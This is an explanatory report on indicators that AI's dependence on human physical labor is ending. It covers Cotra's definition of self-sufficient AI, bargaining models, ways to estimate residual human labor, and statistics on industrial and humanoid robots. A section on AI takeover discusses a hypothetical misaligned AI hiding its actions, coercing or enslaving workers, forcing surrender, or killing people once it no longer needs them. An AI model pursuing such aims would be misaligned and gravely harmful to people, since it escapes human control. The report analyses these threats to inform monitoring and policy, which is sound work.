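# Indicators that AI's dependence on human physical labor is ending

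## Why does AI still need human hands, and what would it mean for that to end?

A large AI model is a file of numbers that does nothing until chips in a data center, a building full of computers, load and run it. People mine the materials for those chips, operate the factories that make them, build the data centers and keep them supplied with electricity. Machines help at every step, but none of these industries would keep producing for long without its workers.

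In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, named the point at which this dependence would end. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain it, that could go on copying itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". Nothing like it exists today. Whether it is near matters a good deal to people who worry about losing control of AI, and outsiders can at least count mines, factories and robots.

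### The work behind a running model

Graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation, last about five to seven years according to AI Impacts, a research group, so data center technicians must keep replacing them. Without new chips, an AI population would dwindle over roughly a decade, though it could last longer by compressing its models to run on fewer chips. Electricity is the more pressing need. People operate the power plants, and they make, deliver and install replacements for the many grid parts that break.

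To make new chips, miners dig high-purity quartz from specialized mines, manufacturers turn it into silicon wafers, and lithography machines print circuits onto the wafers with light. Construction crews build the data centers that house the chips and the power stations that supply their electricity. AI Impacts described the chip supply chain as one of the most complicated ever created, with only a few key firms at each step, in different parts of the world, and much of the know-how in engineers' heads.

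Making robots belongs on the list too, because any machines that replaced these workers would wear out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) says that a material economy without people would have to extract materials, make parts, assemble robots, build new factories and power plants, and produce more chips to train the AI that controls the robots.

The physical work is more scattered than a list of industries suggests. In Cotra and Lee's debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee pointed to people who climb telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable or wriggle through crawl spaces to connect it. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the part of the job that machines cannot.

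### Why the dependence bears on AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control of society, usually because they are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend. In the most extreme version, they kill everyone. The need for human labor is a serious obstacle to this because, as AI Impacts points out, an AI that depends on people would destroy itself by killing them all.

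AI Impacts argued that an AI planning to work out every missing skill for itself afterward would be risking its existence on abilities it had never tried, and that practicing them beforehand would expose it, since people can spot an AI running its own chip plant far more easily than they can spot deceptive intentions. The AI could instead try to persuade or enslave the skilled workers, but it would need their cooperation across many sites and countries. This reasoning assumes an AI with long-term goals and some patience. It applies less to an AI that expects people to shut it down next week and may prefer a poor gamble to none.

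Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research institute RAND, identified the same requirement when his team studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he reported that the AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without human support. It would need the last because survivors would scatter, and reaching them would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

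*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opposing opinions about AI risk, describes one optimistic speaker's argument that superintelligence will arrive before AI can sustain itself, so a collapse of civilization would destroy the AI but leave some people alive. This argument is reassuring only about extinction, and only until AI can sustain itself.

Dependence also gives people bargaining power, and Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, worked out how much. Let θ be an AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could still produce with no human help. Human cooperation is then worth 1 − θ of that output, and an AI that cares nothing for people will never pay more than that for it. Let x be the share of all resources that people must receive, both to keep working and to be as well off as they were before AI. Trade can leave both sides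 better off only while

θ < 1 − x.

If people needed a tenth of all resources, a bargain could in principle hold until the AI could produce nine tenths of its output alone. The inequality does not include the AI's capability. A brilliant AI that still needs electricians has a reason to keep them fed, which a less capable AI that needs nobody lacks. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring AI's dependence on people as well as its capability.

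The model has limits that affect how much people should rely on AI's need for their labor to keep them safe. People could keep some leverage after the dependence ends if they could still seriously harm or hinder the AI. They could also have little leverage while it lasts. If an AI can buy the same work from any of several groups, the groups undercut one another until none gains anything from the deal. Mohseni also grants that an independent AI might leave people alone, though one with open-ended goals could outbid them for land and energy without starting a war. The model assumes, rather than derives, that independence rises with capability, and whether this is happening is an empirical question.

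### What self-sufficiency would require

Cotra's definition requires AI systems to be capable of every task in their own supply chain and to be already deployed, with enough machines under their control to do the work. For example, an AI might be able to run a power plant through robots while utilities still relied on human crews. If everyone then died, the AI might fail to build and deploy the robots before the grid went down. Cotra considers the deployment requirement a merit of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers to race to automate, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI has the abilities.

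To meet the standard, the AI population would have to repair and eventually replace everything it runs on. It would also have to grow, finding new sources of power and raw materials as the old ones ran short, coping with its own pollution, and protecting itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Before then, Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work, people do odd tasks throughout the chain, and nobody knows how replaceable those people are.

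In a later 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, Cotra described three thresholds on the way to self-sufficiency, each of which applies to any industry. An industry reaches adequacy when machines alone could produce any output at all. At parity, removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people would. At supremacy, removing the people would raise output, as it already would in chess, where a human partner makes the computer play worse. Tractors and combine harvesters multiply a farmer's yield, but farming has not reached even adequacy, because without farmers the yield would be zero. Adequacy in making chips and power would still fall a little short of self-sufficiency, since an AI population that made new chips more slowly than its old ones failed would eventually die out.

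### A late milestone

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it firmly while still relying on people for key physical tasks. They might also become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked. In the debate with Lee, she called self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and suggested that weaker milestones, such as a fall in the number of people still needed, would probably matter more for policy.

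*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, also argues that conquerors seldom kill a whole population. By the Observatory's figures, the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that won control by forcing a surrender could keep its human workforce for as long as it needed one. AI's dependence on human labor therefore protects people much better against sudden extermination than against subjugation, and safeguards that wait for clear evidence of self-sufficient AI would probably come too late.

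### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, put the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen. Both forecasts are personal judgments made without a formal model, but the reasons for them are specific enough to check.

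Much of the dispute concerns different kinds of robot. An industrial robot is a programmable arm or similar machine in a factory, usually fixed in place and set up for one task. A general-purpose robot is meant to do many physical tasks with little reprogramming, whatever its shape. A humanoid robot has a human-like torso and arms, and some counts include models that roll on wheels. Humanoid robots are not necessarily general-purpose. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* (2026) found that most buyers of humanoids so far wanted them for research or marketing, because most of the machines could do little useful work.

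Cotra attributes this mainly to the robots' control software. She argued that factories already make humanoid bodies by the thousand, so better software could be put to use in many of them, and that developers have begun to train robots with the methods that worked for language models. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI to become adequate at AI research within a couple of years, reach parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another. She expects the resulting systems to learn new skills, including robot control, from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining steps would be to spread them through the supply chain and build enough machines for them to operate.

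Lee thinks robot bodies are a long way behind as well. The human hand combines dense touch sensing with fine control of force, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days. Even once a prototype matched a person, Lee estimates it would take ten to twenty years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Simpler machines have spread slowly. Six years earlier, Lee thought Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which carry lunch at four miles an hour, were about to be everywhere, but they still aren't. The driverless-taxi company Waymo has software that works and still needs years to scale up.

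Cotra asked whether the number of good robots clearly doubling every year for several years would settle the matter, as similar growth has for solar panels. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once mass production starts, but said reliability does not improve as predictably. Waymo's software handled 99% of situations a decade ago, and nobody could tell then how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

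The Starship comparison is the weaker part of Lee's case. Lunch delivery has thin margins, which Lee himself suspects slowed the company down, whereas AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. He did question whether labor is what limits chip factories, and whether AI could acquire the unwritten knowledge of the people who run them. But his better argument is that installing a specialized robot that does 95 to 99% of a job and hiring a person to carry parts to it is usually cheaper than building a machine that does everything. To be self-sufficient, AI would need to automate the last few percent too, in thousands of upstream trades where nobody stands to make a fortune by doing so. Cotra's answer is that general-purpose robots will take over these tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the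 same time. She may well be right, but her answer depends on a kind of machine that has not yet been proven in real workplaces, and her expectation that profit will drive automation is least convincing for these leftover jobs.

Lee and Cotra therefore differ on which robots to watch. Lee considers humanoids the key indicator. If robotics advanced rapidly but few humanoids were in production, he would see it as a sign that people remain essential. A surge in the number of humanoids, even ones with clumsy hands, would suggest to him that he was wrong. Cotra would accept any kind of robot, as long as automation kept taking over more of the supply chain, and would move her dates later if general-purpose robotics stagnated.

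Two other routes need few or no robots, so they would not show up in robot statistics. AI could direct human workers, and software agents can already hire people for errands through RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined the marketplace as a channel for attacks. AI might also design microscopic or partly biological machines that copy themselves from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Cotra takes this possibility seriously, though Lee suspects such machines would take decades to develop.

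## Which measurements would show the dependence shrinking?

Most of the available statistics count robots, because robots are much easier to count than the people AI could do without. In a debate with Lee, Cotra asked for a more direct number, which is how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. Residual human labor counts the rest, the people still needed to keep AI's physical supply chain running at a given moment. Cotra guessed that today's AI population needs tens of millions of them. Lee did not object, but neither had calculated the figure.

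The number of workers an AI depends on matters long before it reaches zero. An AI that needs millions of workers in dozens of countries has to keep whole societies functioning and more or less willing. Cotra pointed out that if it needed only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would become a serious part of the risk. A fall from 50,000 workers to 5,000 would matter far more than a fall from 20 million to 19 million, so a chart of residual human labor should give equal space to each tenfold drop.

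### What makes a trend informative

A trend is good evidence about dependence only if it would look different if people were becoming dispensable. Robot sales often fail this test because they would rise both in the future Lee expects, where a person still does the last few percent of each job, and in the one Cotra expects, where that person is eventually no longer needed.

Sales are the number of robots shipped in a year, while the operational stock is the number in use at a given date. The stock grows only when shipments exceed retirements. A fleet of 100,000 robots that each last two years needs 50,000 new ones annually to stay the same size, so high sales can be a sign of poor durability. Robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 employees, has risen in North America since 2024, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. But density rises both when a factory buys robots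 and when it keeps the same robots and lays off staff.

The share of work that machines do is even easier to misread, because machines can take over nearly all the work while removing people would still stop all production. Farms would produce nothing without farmers, and Cotra estimated in Planned Obsolescence that yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because the farmers and the machines need each other.

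Laboratory demonstrations and factory orders are leading indicators, which change before people become unnecessary, while a fall in the hours people work is a lagging one. Cotra would like to see a graph with separate lines for the quality of robot hands and the production of humanoids. She also asked whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem is largely cost, which tends to fall with mass production. If nobody can build one at any price, a forecast of robot sales is little help for judging progress in dexterous work.

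Leading indicators can raise false alarms, but the most direct test, letting machines run an industry alone, might never take place. Cotra doubts that anyone would notice when machines first became barely able to do this, since no company would hand an industry over to them at that point.

The most troublesome distinction is between inputs, such as robots shipped, and outcomes, such as people no longer needed. Amazon operates over a million mobile warehouse robots alongside human workers, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by the researcher Damon Binder. The size of that fleet does not show how many of those workers Amazon could lose before parcels stopped moving.

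### From output to people

For a single industry, let Q be its yearly output, h the labor input per unit (human hours spent on each wafer, megawatt-hour or ton of ore) and H the hours one person works in a year. The work then takes Q × h ÷ H people. Many sites also need a minimum crew whatever their output, because somebody has to be there when a pump fails. If there are S similar sites and each must employ at least m people, the industry's residual human labor is roughly

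N = max(Q × h ÷ H, S × m).

The total for AI is the sum over every industry in its supply chain, counting only the output and sites that AI relies on.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 sites with 40 workers each, and robots take over 95% of the hours. The remaining work would occupy 2,000 people, or two per site. But suppose each site must also have at least one person present around the clock. A week has 168 hours and a full-time worker covers about 40, so each site needs 4.2 workers, or about five after allowing for holidays, illness and training. The industry therefore needs 5,000 people. If robots took over 99% of the hours, the remaining work would occupy only 400 people, but the industry would still need 5,000 to keep every site staffed.

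Getting below that would require staffing the sites differently. If each site could safely wait a few hours for help, one crew of five might look after ten sites, and 500 people would be enough. It would therefore be useful to measure how long sites can run unattended, as well as how many hours of work they use. Payroll records would at least include the five-person crews, while a study limited to which tasks robots can do would probably miss them, because much of a crew's job is waiting.

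### One task in twenty

A Siemens factory in Amberg, Bavaria, that makes machine controllers produces around 20 times what it did when it opened in 1989, with approximately the same number of workers, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived*. In the formula, Q rose about twentyfold and h fell by about 95%, so the workforce stayed about the same size.

Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to the whole economy. Binder, who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do the cognitive work people do. If people must still handle one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. Binder argues that by then engineers will probably have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks.

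The economists Jones and Tonetti are more cautious about growth. In their model every task is essential, so total production stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite, and the tasks that improve least hold back the rest. This conflicts with Binder less than it seems to, since a 20-fold expansion is also finite. But it makes growth depend heavily on whether the freed workers can do the job that remains. If that job is repairing lithography machines, a million former office workers may not help much. Binder replies that AI could talk them through unfamiliar manual work with little training.

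Even if Binder is right about all this, AI would depend on human labor throughout the expansion. The same number of people would be working at the end as at the beginning, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* explicitly assumes that human labor is available for the hardest jobs. If those people died, a supply chain that still needed them for one task in 20 could stop completely, however large it had grown.

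Lee's point about the last few percent of tasks concerns this second problem. Those tasks are scattered, and each needs somebody nearby. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers. Lee did not find that plausible, though he could not say whether the true figure was millions or hundreds of millions. A twentyfold expansion could make the problem worse, because new mines and power lines would need their own crews.

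Binder's series gives some idea of what the leftover work would be. It uses US data on occupations to break down the labor behind an economy that produces only what it needs to expand:

| Type of work | Share of labor |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible for a remote worker | More than half |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% |
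| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% |

About half of the manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoors and 18% is in maintenance and repair. Binder guesses that if people had to automate everything today, with human-level AI to help, "a few percent would defeat us". The hardest tasks would be routing floppy cables and working by touch where nobody can see, such as on fasteners inside cabinets.

If AI's supply chain employed 30 million people, 3% of them would still be 900,000. Repair work is also very scattered, because things break wherever they are installed. Binder's answer is to redesign the equipment so that a machine can pull out a failed module and send it to a workshop. That could reduce minimum crew sizes as well as hours, and data centers already do some of it. It would help much less in old plants designed for people to maintain, which owners would have to rebuild, replace or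 keep staffing.

### Why employment could rise first

The number of manual workers might rise before it falls. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) predicts a period in which AI watches human workers through cameras and directs them in real time, before robots replace them. It tentatively estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold in this period. Individual workers would become about twice as productive, and better-run firms would add a further factor of about three. The number of manual workers might also double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. Binder similarly thinks more people might work in factories during a boom in robot building.

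In such a boom, hours per unit would fall while employment rose, and anyone watching only employment would conclude that people were becoming more essential. Employment figures also wouldn't show a change in the kind of work AI needed from people. Cotra wanted to know how many of the remaining workers must have specialized expertise and how many an AI could direct through an earpiece. Experts in running a chip factory have some bargaining power because they are hard to replace, while people who carry boxes on instruction have much less, even if there are more of them. Lee thinks a society in which AI directs workers this way could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he believes it would need tens of millions of workers.

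### Mapping the supply chain

To replace the guesswork, Cotra proposed that someone map the whole AI production stack, from TSMC's chip factories to power production, and record what people and robots do at each step. The map would show how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain an AI population of millions. If her forecast is right, robots should take over noticeably more of the steps within a few years.

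A difficulty is deciding where the map ends. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, doubted that anyone could separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Binder's method offers a place to start, although he uses it to calculate growth rather than to count workers. Governments publish input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Let A be a table of the inputs, in dollars, that go into each dollar of an industry's output, including replacements for worn-out equipment. Let d be the list of goods and services that AI's operators buy. Total production x has to cover both, so

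x = Ax + d, and therefore x = (I − A)⁻¹d,

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number one. Multiplying each industry's entry in x by its human hours per dollar, adding up the results and dividing by H gives a first estimate of the number of people behind AI.

A measurement based on the detailed US tables that Binder used would be rough. The tables cover 402 industries, but they describe the economy of 2017 and average over whole industries, so they don't separate an advanced chip factory from the rest of a broader category. As AI Impacts noted, the steps in making chips are also spread around the world, so one country's tables would leave out many of the workers.

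The method also counts how many people are employed, not how many are needed. Some jobs could go undone for years without much harm to AI, while an unrepaired grid might fail within days. An estimate of residual human labor therefore has to specify how long AI systems must keep running. It should probably also include the people who support essential workers, such as the farmers who grow food for electricians.

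### Humanoids or any machine that works

Lee watches humanoid robots because a company can put one in a job designed for a person, including the job's odd tasks. If humanoids took a growing share of such jobs, Lee could imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so. Cotra accepts that humanoids might be special in this way but thinks specialized robots could account for much of the fall in human labor.

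Other researchers mostly expect humanoids to matter most early on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that demand for them will be high at first, because most equipment suits human bodies, and will then shift to special-purpose robots and workplaces designed around them. Forethought expects much the same. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calls humanoids "probably not the most efficient way to automate physical work". For delivery, for example, he thinks a self-driving vehicle makes more sense than a robot in the driver's seat. He uses humanoids in his calculations as a conservative case.

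But Binder also thinks that "somewhat-humanoid bodies" could do most installation, maintenance and repair, since existing sites have openings and tools sized for people. These tasks make up only about 6% of the labor he examined, but they include many of the jobs that would keep AI dependent on people. Lee's signal therefore works well for existing workplaces but poorly for new ones. Humanoid numbers could stay low while companies built plants that needed no people, or rise sharply because households wanted help with chores. Epoch AI covers a wider range of robots by studying humanoids, four-legged robots, arms, wheeled robots and drones.

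Crew sizes would be better evidence than any of these counts. If specialized robots spread and crews stopped shrinking at a few people per site, Lee would look right. If those last few people also left and few humanoids replaced them, Cotra's broader measure would have been the better one.

### What governments could count

Official statistics are far from measuring any of this. The US Census Bureau has added questions about robot purchases, a step welcomed in a call for a "robot census" published by NYU Stern, New York University's business school. Another of the bureau's surveys periodically asks businesses about their use of AI and other advanced technologies, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025). Both surveys focus on what firms buy and use. The House Education and Workforce Committee's *AWARE Act* (2026), a bill dated June 4, notes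 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not design its surveys to give timely measures of AI's effects on hiring or hours. A Senate bill introduced the same day would create a national robotics commission, but its subject is American competitiveness, according to Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan robotics bill to develop U.S. leadership strategy* (2026).

One proposal is for governments to publish a national index of robot labor capacity. For each type of robot, statisticians would multiply the number in operation by the hours each works in a year and by a factor for how much of a person's task it can do. A million robots working 6,000 hours a year with a factor of 0.8 would supply 4.8 billion hours of labor, as much as 2.4 million people working 2,000 hours each. The factor is the hardest of the three numbers to measure, and lowering it to 0.5 would reduce the equivalent to 1.5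 million people.

The index would be better than counting robots, because idle machines would add nothing to it. But it would still measure how much work machines do rather than how many people AI needs, and the Amberg factory shows that machine work can grow enormously without reducing the number of people needed. A statistical agency could track dependence better by asking mines, power plants and chip factories how many human hours each unit of output takes, and the fewest people they ever have on site while running.

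## How many robots are being made, and how fast is the number growing?

Governments don't yet collect data on hours and minimum crews in this way, but the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body in Frankfurt, has compiled robot statistics for three decades. According to IFR's September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and the operational stock grew by 9% to 5 million. Humanoids are far rarer, with counts for 2025 ranging from about 7,000 to more than 20,000, depending on the source and what it includes. But humanoid shipments have lately doubled about every six months, while the industrial stock takes about eight years to double.

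### Five million industrial robots

IFR (2026) counts only reprogrammable manipulators with three or more axes of movement. It therefore leaves out much of the automation in AI's supply chain, such as driverless mining trucks and lithography machines.

At 9% annual growth, the stock doubles in 8.0 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.09). Growth used to be a little faster. IFR's president noted that the stock had more than doubled in seven years, which takes an average of over 10% a year. If it kept growing at 9%, the stock would reach 10 million in about 2033 and 100 million, the smaller of the two robot populations Lee had in mind, in about 2060.

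Even 9% growth may be hard to sustain. IFR expects installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year, and a growing share of them will replace old machines. Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026) puts the stock at the end of 2024 at about 4.66 million. Factories installed about 600,000 robots in 2025 and ended the year with about 5 million, so they retired roughly 260,000, or somewhat fewer if IFR rounded the 5 million down. They were installing about that many a year a decade or so ago, so an industrial robot seems to last ten years or more. If the average life is twelve years, keeping a fleet of 5 million the same size will eventually take over 400,000 new robots a year, about two thirds of what factories now install.

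China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of the world total. The United States came second with almost 38,500, up 12%, and Japan third with about 36,200, down 19%. Installations in the European Union fell by 11% (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). Subtracting China's figures from the world totals leaves about 247,000 robots in both 2024 and 2025, so all of the growth in 2025 came from China.

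Chinese makers supplied 55% of the robots installed in China, a slightly smaller share than the year before. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), electronics factories installed 96,400, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery plants 78,700. Electronics is the closest of these to AI's supply chain, but it includes phones and televisions. IFR's headline figures provide very little information about mines, power lines or the chip factories of Taiwan, where a stoppage would hurt AI most.

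### Density and its denominator

South Korea has the highest robot density, with 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, followed by Singapore with 873 and Germany with 469. IFR gives a world average of 152.

That average needs to be read with care, because it also changes when labor data are revised. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) gave 162 for 2023 and ranked China third in the world. For 2024, IFR gave a world average of 132 and ranked China 22nd, with 166. The average fell because China's statistics bureau had issued new labor data, which raised the number of workers in the calculation. The latest rise, from 132 to 152, is 15% in a year when the stock of robots grew by 9%. The number of manufacturing workers worldwide would have to have fallen by about 5% to explain the difference, so the worker count was probably revised again.

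Service robots are even harder to track. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, according to the IFR release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Almost half of them move goods. But the figures cover a sample of 238 suppliers that changes every year, and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry. It strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's, so a doubling time would mean little. Suppliers also sold 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly for household chores, so a combined total for all these machines would consist almost entirely of household robots.

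### Why the humanoid counts disagree

Most counts of humanoid robots come from market research firms. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported Omdia's estimate for 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* and Interact Analysis gave higher estimates for that year. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compared Counterpoint's figure with one from Smart Analytics Global, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gave IDC's figure. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) also made its first count, which Reuters reported in *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026).

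| Who counted | What they counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | Sales of robots over 140 cm for professional and industrial use | about 7,000 | – |
| Omdia | Shipments | about 13,000 | – |
| Counterpoint Research (2026) | Installations in 2025, shipments in 2026 | 16,000 | over 22,000 |
| Interact Analysis | Production | over 20,000 | – |
| Smart Analytics Global | Shipments | – | 19,100 |
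| IDC | Shipments | – | nearly 25,000 |

Estimates for 2025 differ partly because some count robots made and others count robots shipped. Production figures include robots that makers keep as prototypes, lend for trials or use themselves.

Size limits affect the counts more. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, sells mainly the G1, a small humanoid popular with researchers, which falls below IFR's height limit. IFR also excludes consumer and military models, but it does not require legs. Counterpoint's coverage also includes Galbot, whose S1 has two arms and wheels. Companies can also choose definitions that suit them. UBTECH counts only humanoids over 160 cm that are neither toys nor remote-controlled. On that basis, it sold 1,079 in 2025 and ranked itself first in the world, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*. Omdia had nearly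 the same number for UBTECH but ranked it third.

The disagreement about early 2026 is simpler and comes mostly from different figures for two companies. TechNode's breakdown of the 19,100 count lists about 8,400 robots from AgiBot, a Shanghai company, and 5,900 from Unitree, while Counterpoint Research lists about 9,700 and more than 7,000. Those differences account for roughly 2,400 of the 2,900-robot gap between the totals. IDC's figure for AgiBot is over 8,600. A Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese makers alone had shipped over 30,000 robots, more than any of the research firms counted worldwide.

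Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) warns that many of the estimates rest on what companies report about themselves. AgiBot now cites Counterpoint's figure of 9,700 for its own shipments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. AgiBot's production claims are at least consistent with analysts' shipment figures for the company, which add up to about 19,500 since the start of 2025. It announced its 10,000th humanoid in March 2026, according to AAP's *AGIBOT Reaches 10,000 Units as Real-World Demand for Robots Accelerates*, and a total of 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

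Chinese companies make the large majority of the robots. Estimates of their share range from around 85% of shipments in 2025, which Fortune (2026) took from Barclays, to more than 97% in the first half of 2026. IDC's lower figure of 77.9% for China probably describes where buyers received the robots, since IDC (2026) had itself expected Chinese vendors to hold 95% of the market in 2025.

### Doubling every six months

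Smart Analytics Global's count rose from about 5,100 robots in the first half of 2025 to 19,100 a year later, doubling every 6.3 months. Counterpoint's estimate of nearly 300% growth implies a doubling time of six months, and IDC's estimate of 432% implies five. The firms agree more closely on growth than on totals, because a firm that uses the same definition every year can measure growth fairly well even if its totals are wrong.

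If humanoid shipments started from 50,000 in 2026 and kept doubling every six months, they would reach 200,000 in 2027 and 800,000 in 2028, when they would overtake shipments of industrial robots. They would reach 12.8 million in 2030 and about 800 million in 2033, roughly one for every ten people alive.

Production is unlikely to keep growing as fast as it did in 2025. Interact Analysis found a tenfold rise that year, from under 2,000 robots, whereas Counterpoint expects shipments to grow about threefold in 2026. Fast growth is easy when it starts near zero, and it is weak evidence of demand. China has around 150 companies making humanoids, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. If each built 50 robots to show investors and customers, they would produce 7,500, more than half of Omdia's world total for 2025. Much of the early demand has also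 come from research and entertainment, and those buyers could have all the robots they want before factories start ordering in bulk.

Growth may already have slowed somewhat in the third quarter of 2026. Makers shipped just over 16,000 humanoids, according to Counterpoint's count in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* (2026), which is 45% above the quarterly average for the first half of the year. The midpoints of the two periods are four and a half months apart, so the doubling time was about eight months. AgiBot's share of shipments fell from 43% to 28.8%, or about 4,600 robots. This was slightly below its quarterly average in the first half, so all the growth came from its competitors. One quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown, and doubling in eight months is still very fast for a manufactured machine.

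Rapid growth also hides poor durability. Suppose humanoids last three years and shipments quadruple annually. Makers then ship 64 times as many robots this year as they did three years ago, so only one new robot in 64 replaces an old one. If shipments leveled off, within three years every new robot would be a replacement and the fleet would stop growing. By Counterpoint's figures, makers shipped about two thirds of all existing humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, so there has hardly been time to learn how long they last.

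Cotra asked Lee whether several years of doubling in the number of good robots would settle their dispute. Humanoid shipments have now more than doubled two years in a row. Shipment counts don't show whether the robots are good, however, and IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of those sold in 2025 were not doing productive work.

### Screws, magnets and hands

Makers can buy parts for a few thousand robots from suppliers that mainly serve other industries, but making millions would require dedicated supply chains.

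Each powered joint needs an actuator, which combines a motor with gears or a screw to produce movement. A ball screw turns the motor's rotation into a straight push. MERICS found that three companies, Schaeffler in Germany and THK and NSK in Japan, make 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. If each humanoid contained ten of these screws, 50,000 humanoids would need 500,000, and the 1.2 million that Bank of America expects makers to ship in 2030 would need 12 million.

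Robot motors need strong permanent magnets, and China dominates the supply of the rare-earth metals in them. This gives Chinese robot makers an advantage and puts others at risk, because a trade dispute could cut off the magnets even if ore were plentiful. Batteries seem to be the smallest problem, because electric cars already support an enormous battery industry. GAC, a Chinese carmaker, uses batteries derived from its cars in its GoMate robot. MERICS estimates that China controls 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid parts, but Chinese robot makers still depend heavily on computing modules from the American company Nvidia.

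This evidence shows that a few suppliers dominate, but not that they can't expand. Shipments have roughly quadrupled in a year, and parts supply hasn't visibly limited them. Designers can also use geared motors instead of some screws. Precision screws still seem the most likely of these parts to cause delays, because so few companies make them well.

Weak hands limit what work humanoid robots can take over much more than how many units companies can sell. MERICS describes Chinese humanoids as struggling to assemble cables and insert small parts, which are close to the tasks Binder expected to be among the last to be automated. Many companies ship robots with clumsy hands anyway, so shipments could keep doubling for years without this problem being solved.

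### Targets and forecasts

In May 2025 Elon Musk said he wanted Tesla to produce a million Optimus humanoids within five years. Tesla delivered 150 that year, according to an Omdia estimate reported in All About Industries. To reach a million in total by the end of 2030, it would have to increase its output more than fivefold every year. Tesla is now converting a car plant in Fremont, California, to make Optimus.

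China has done better at meeting its targets. MERICS cites a target of more than 10,000 humanoids by 2025 and puts Chinese production that year at 12,800. UBTECH has raised its 2026 target for Walker S humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. It delivered only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of 2026, so it needs at least 4,000 Walker S deliveries in the second half to reach that target.

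Analysts' forecasts, by contrast, have tended to be too low. IFR expected 575,000 industrial installations in 2025 but counted over 600,000. In January 2026, Morgan Stanley doubled its forecast of humanoid sales for the year from 14,000 to 28,000, a figure that Fortune gives for China alone. Reuters reported Bank of America's forecasts, TechNode reported those of Smart Analytics Global, and an article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026) reported Morgan Stanley's for 2030.

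| Forecaster | Coverage | Shipments in 2026 | Shipments in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | China; for 2030, sales to outside customers only | about 28,000 | 446,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | World | over 50,000 | – |
| Smart Analytics Global | World | 60,000 | 500,000 |
| IDC | World | – | over 510,000 |
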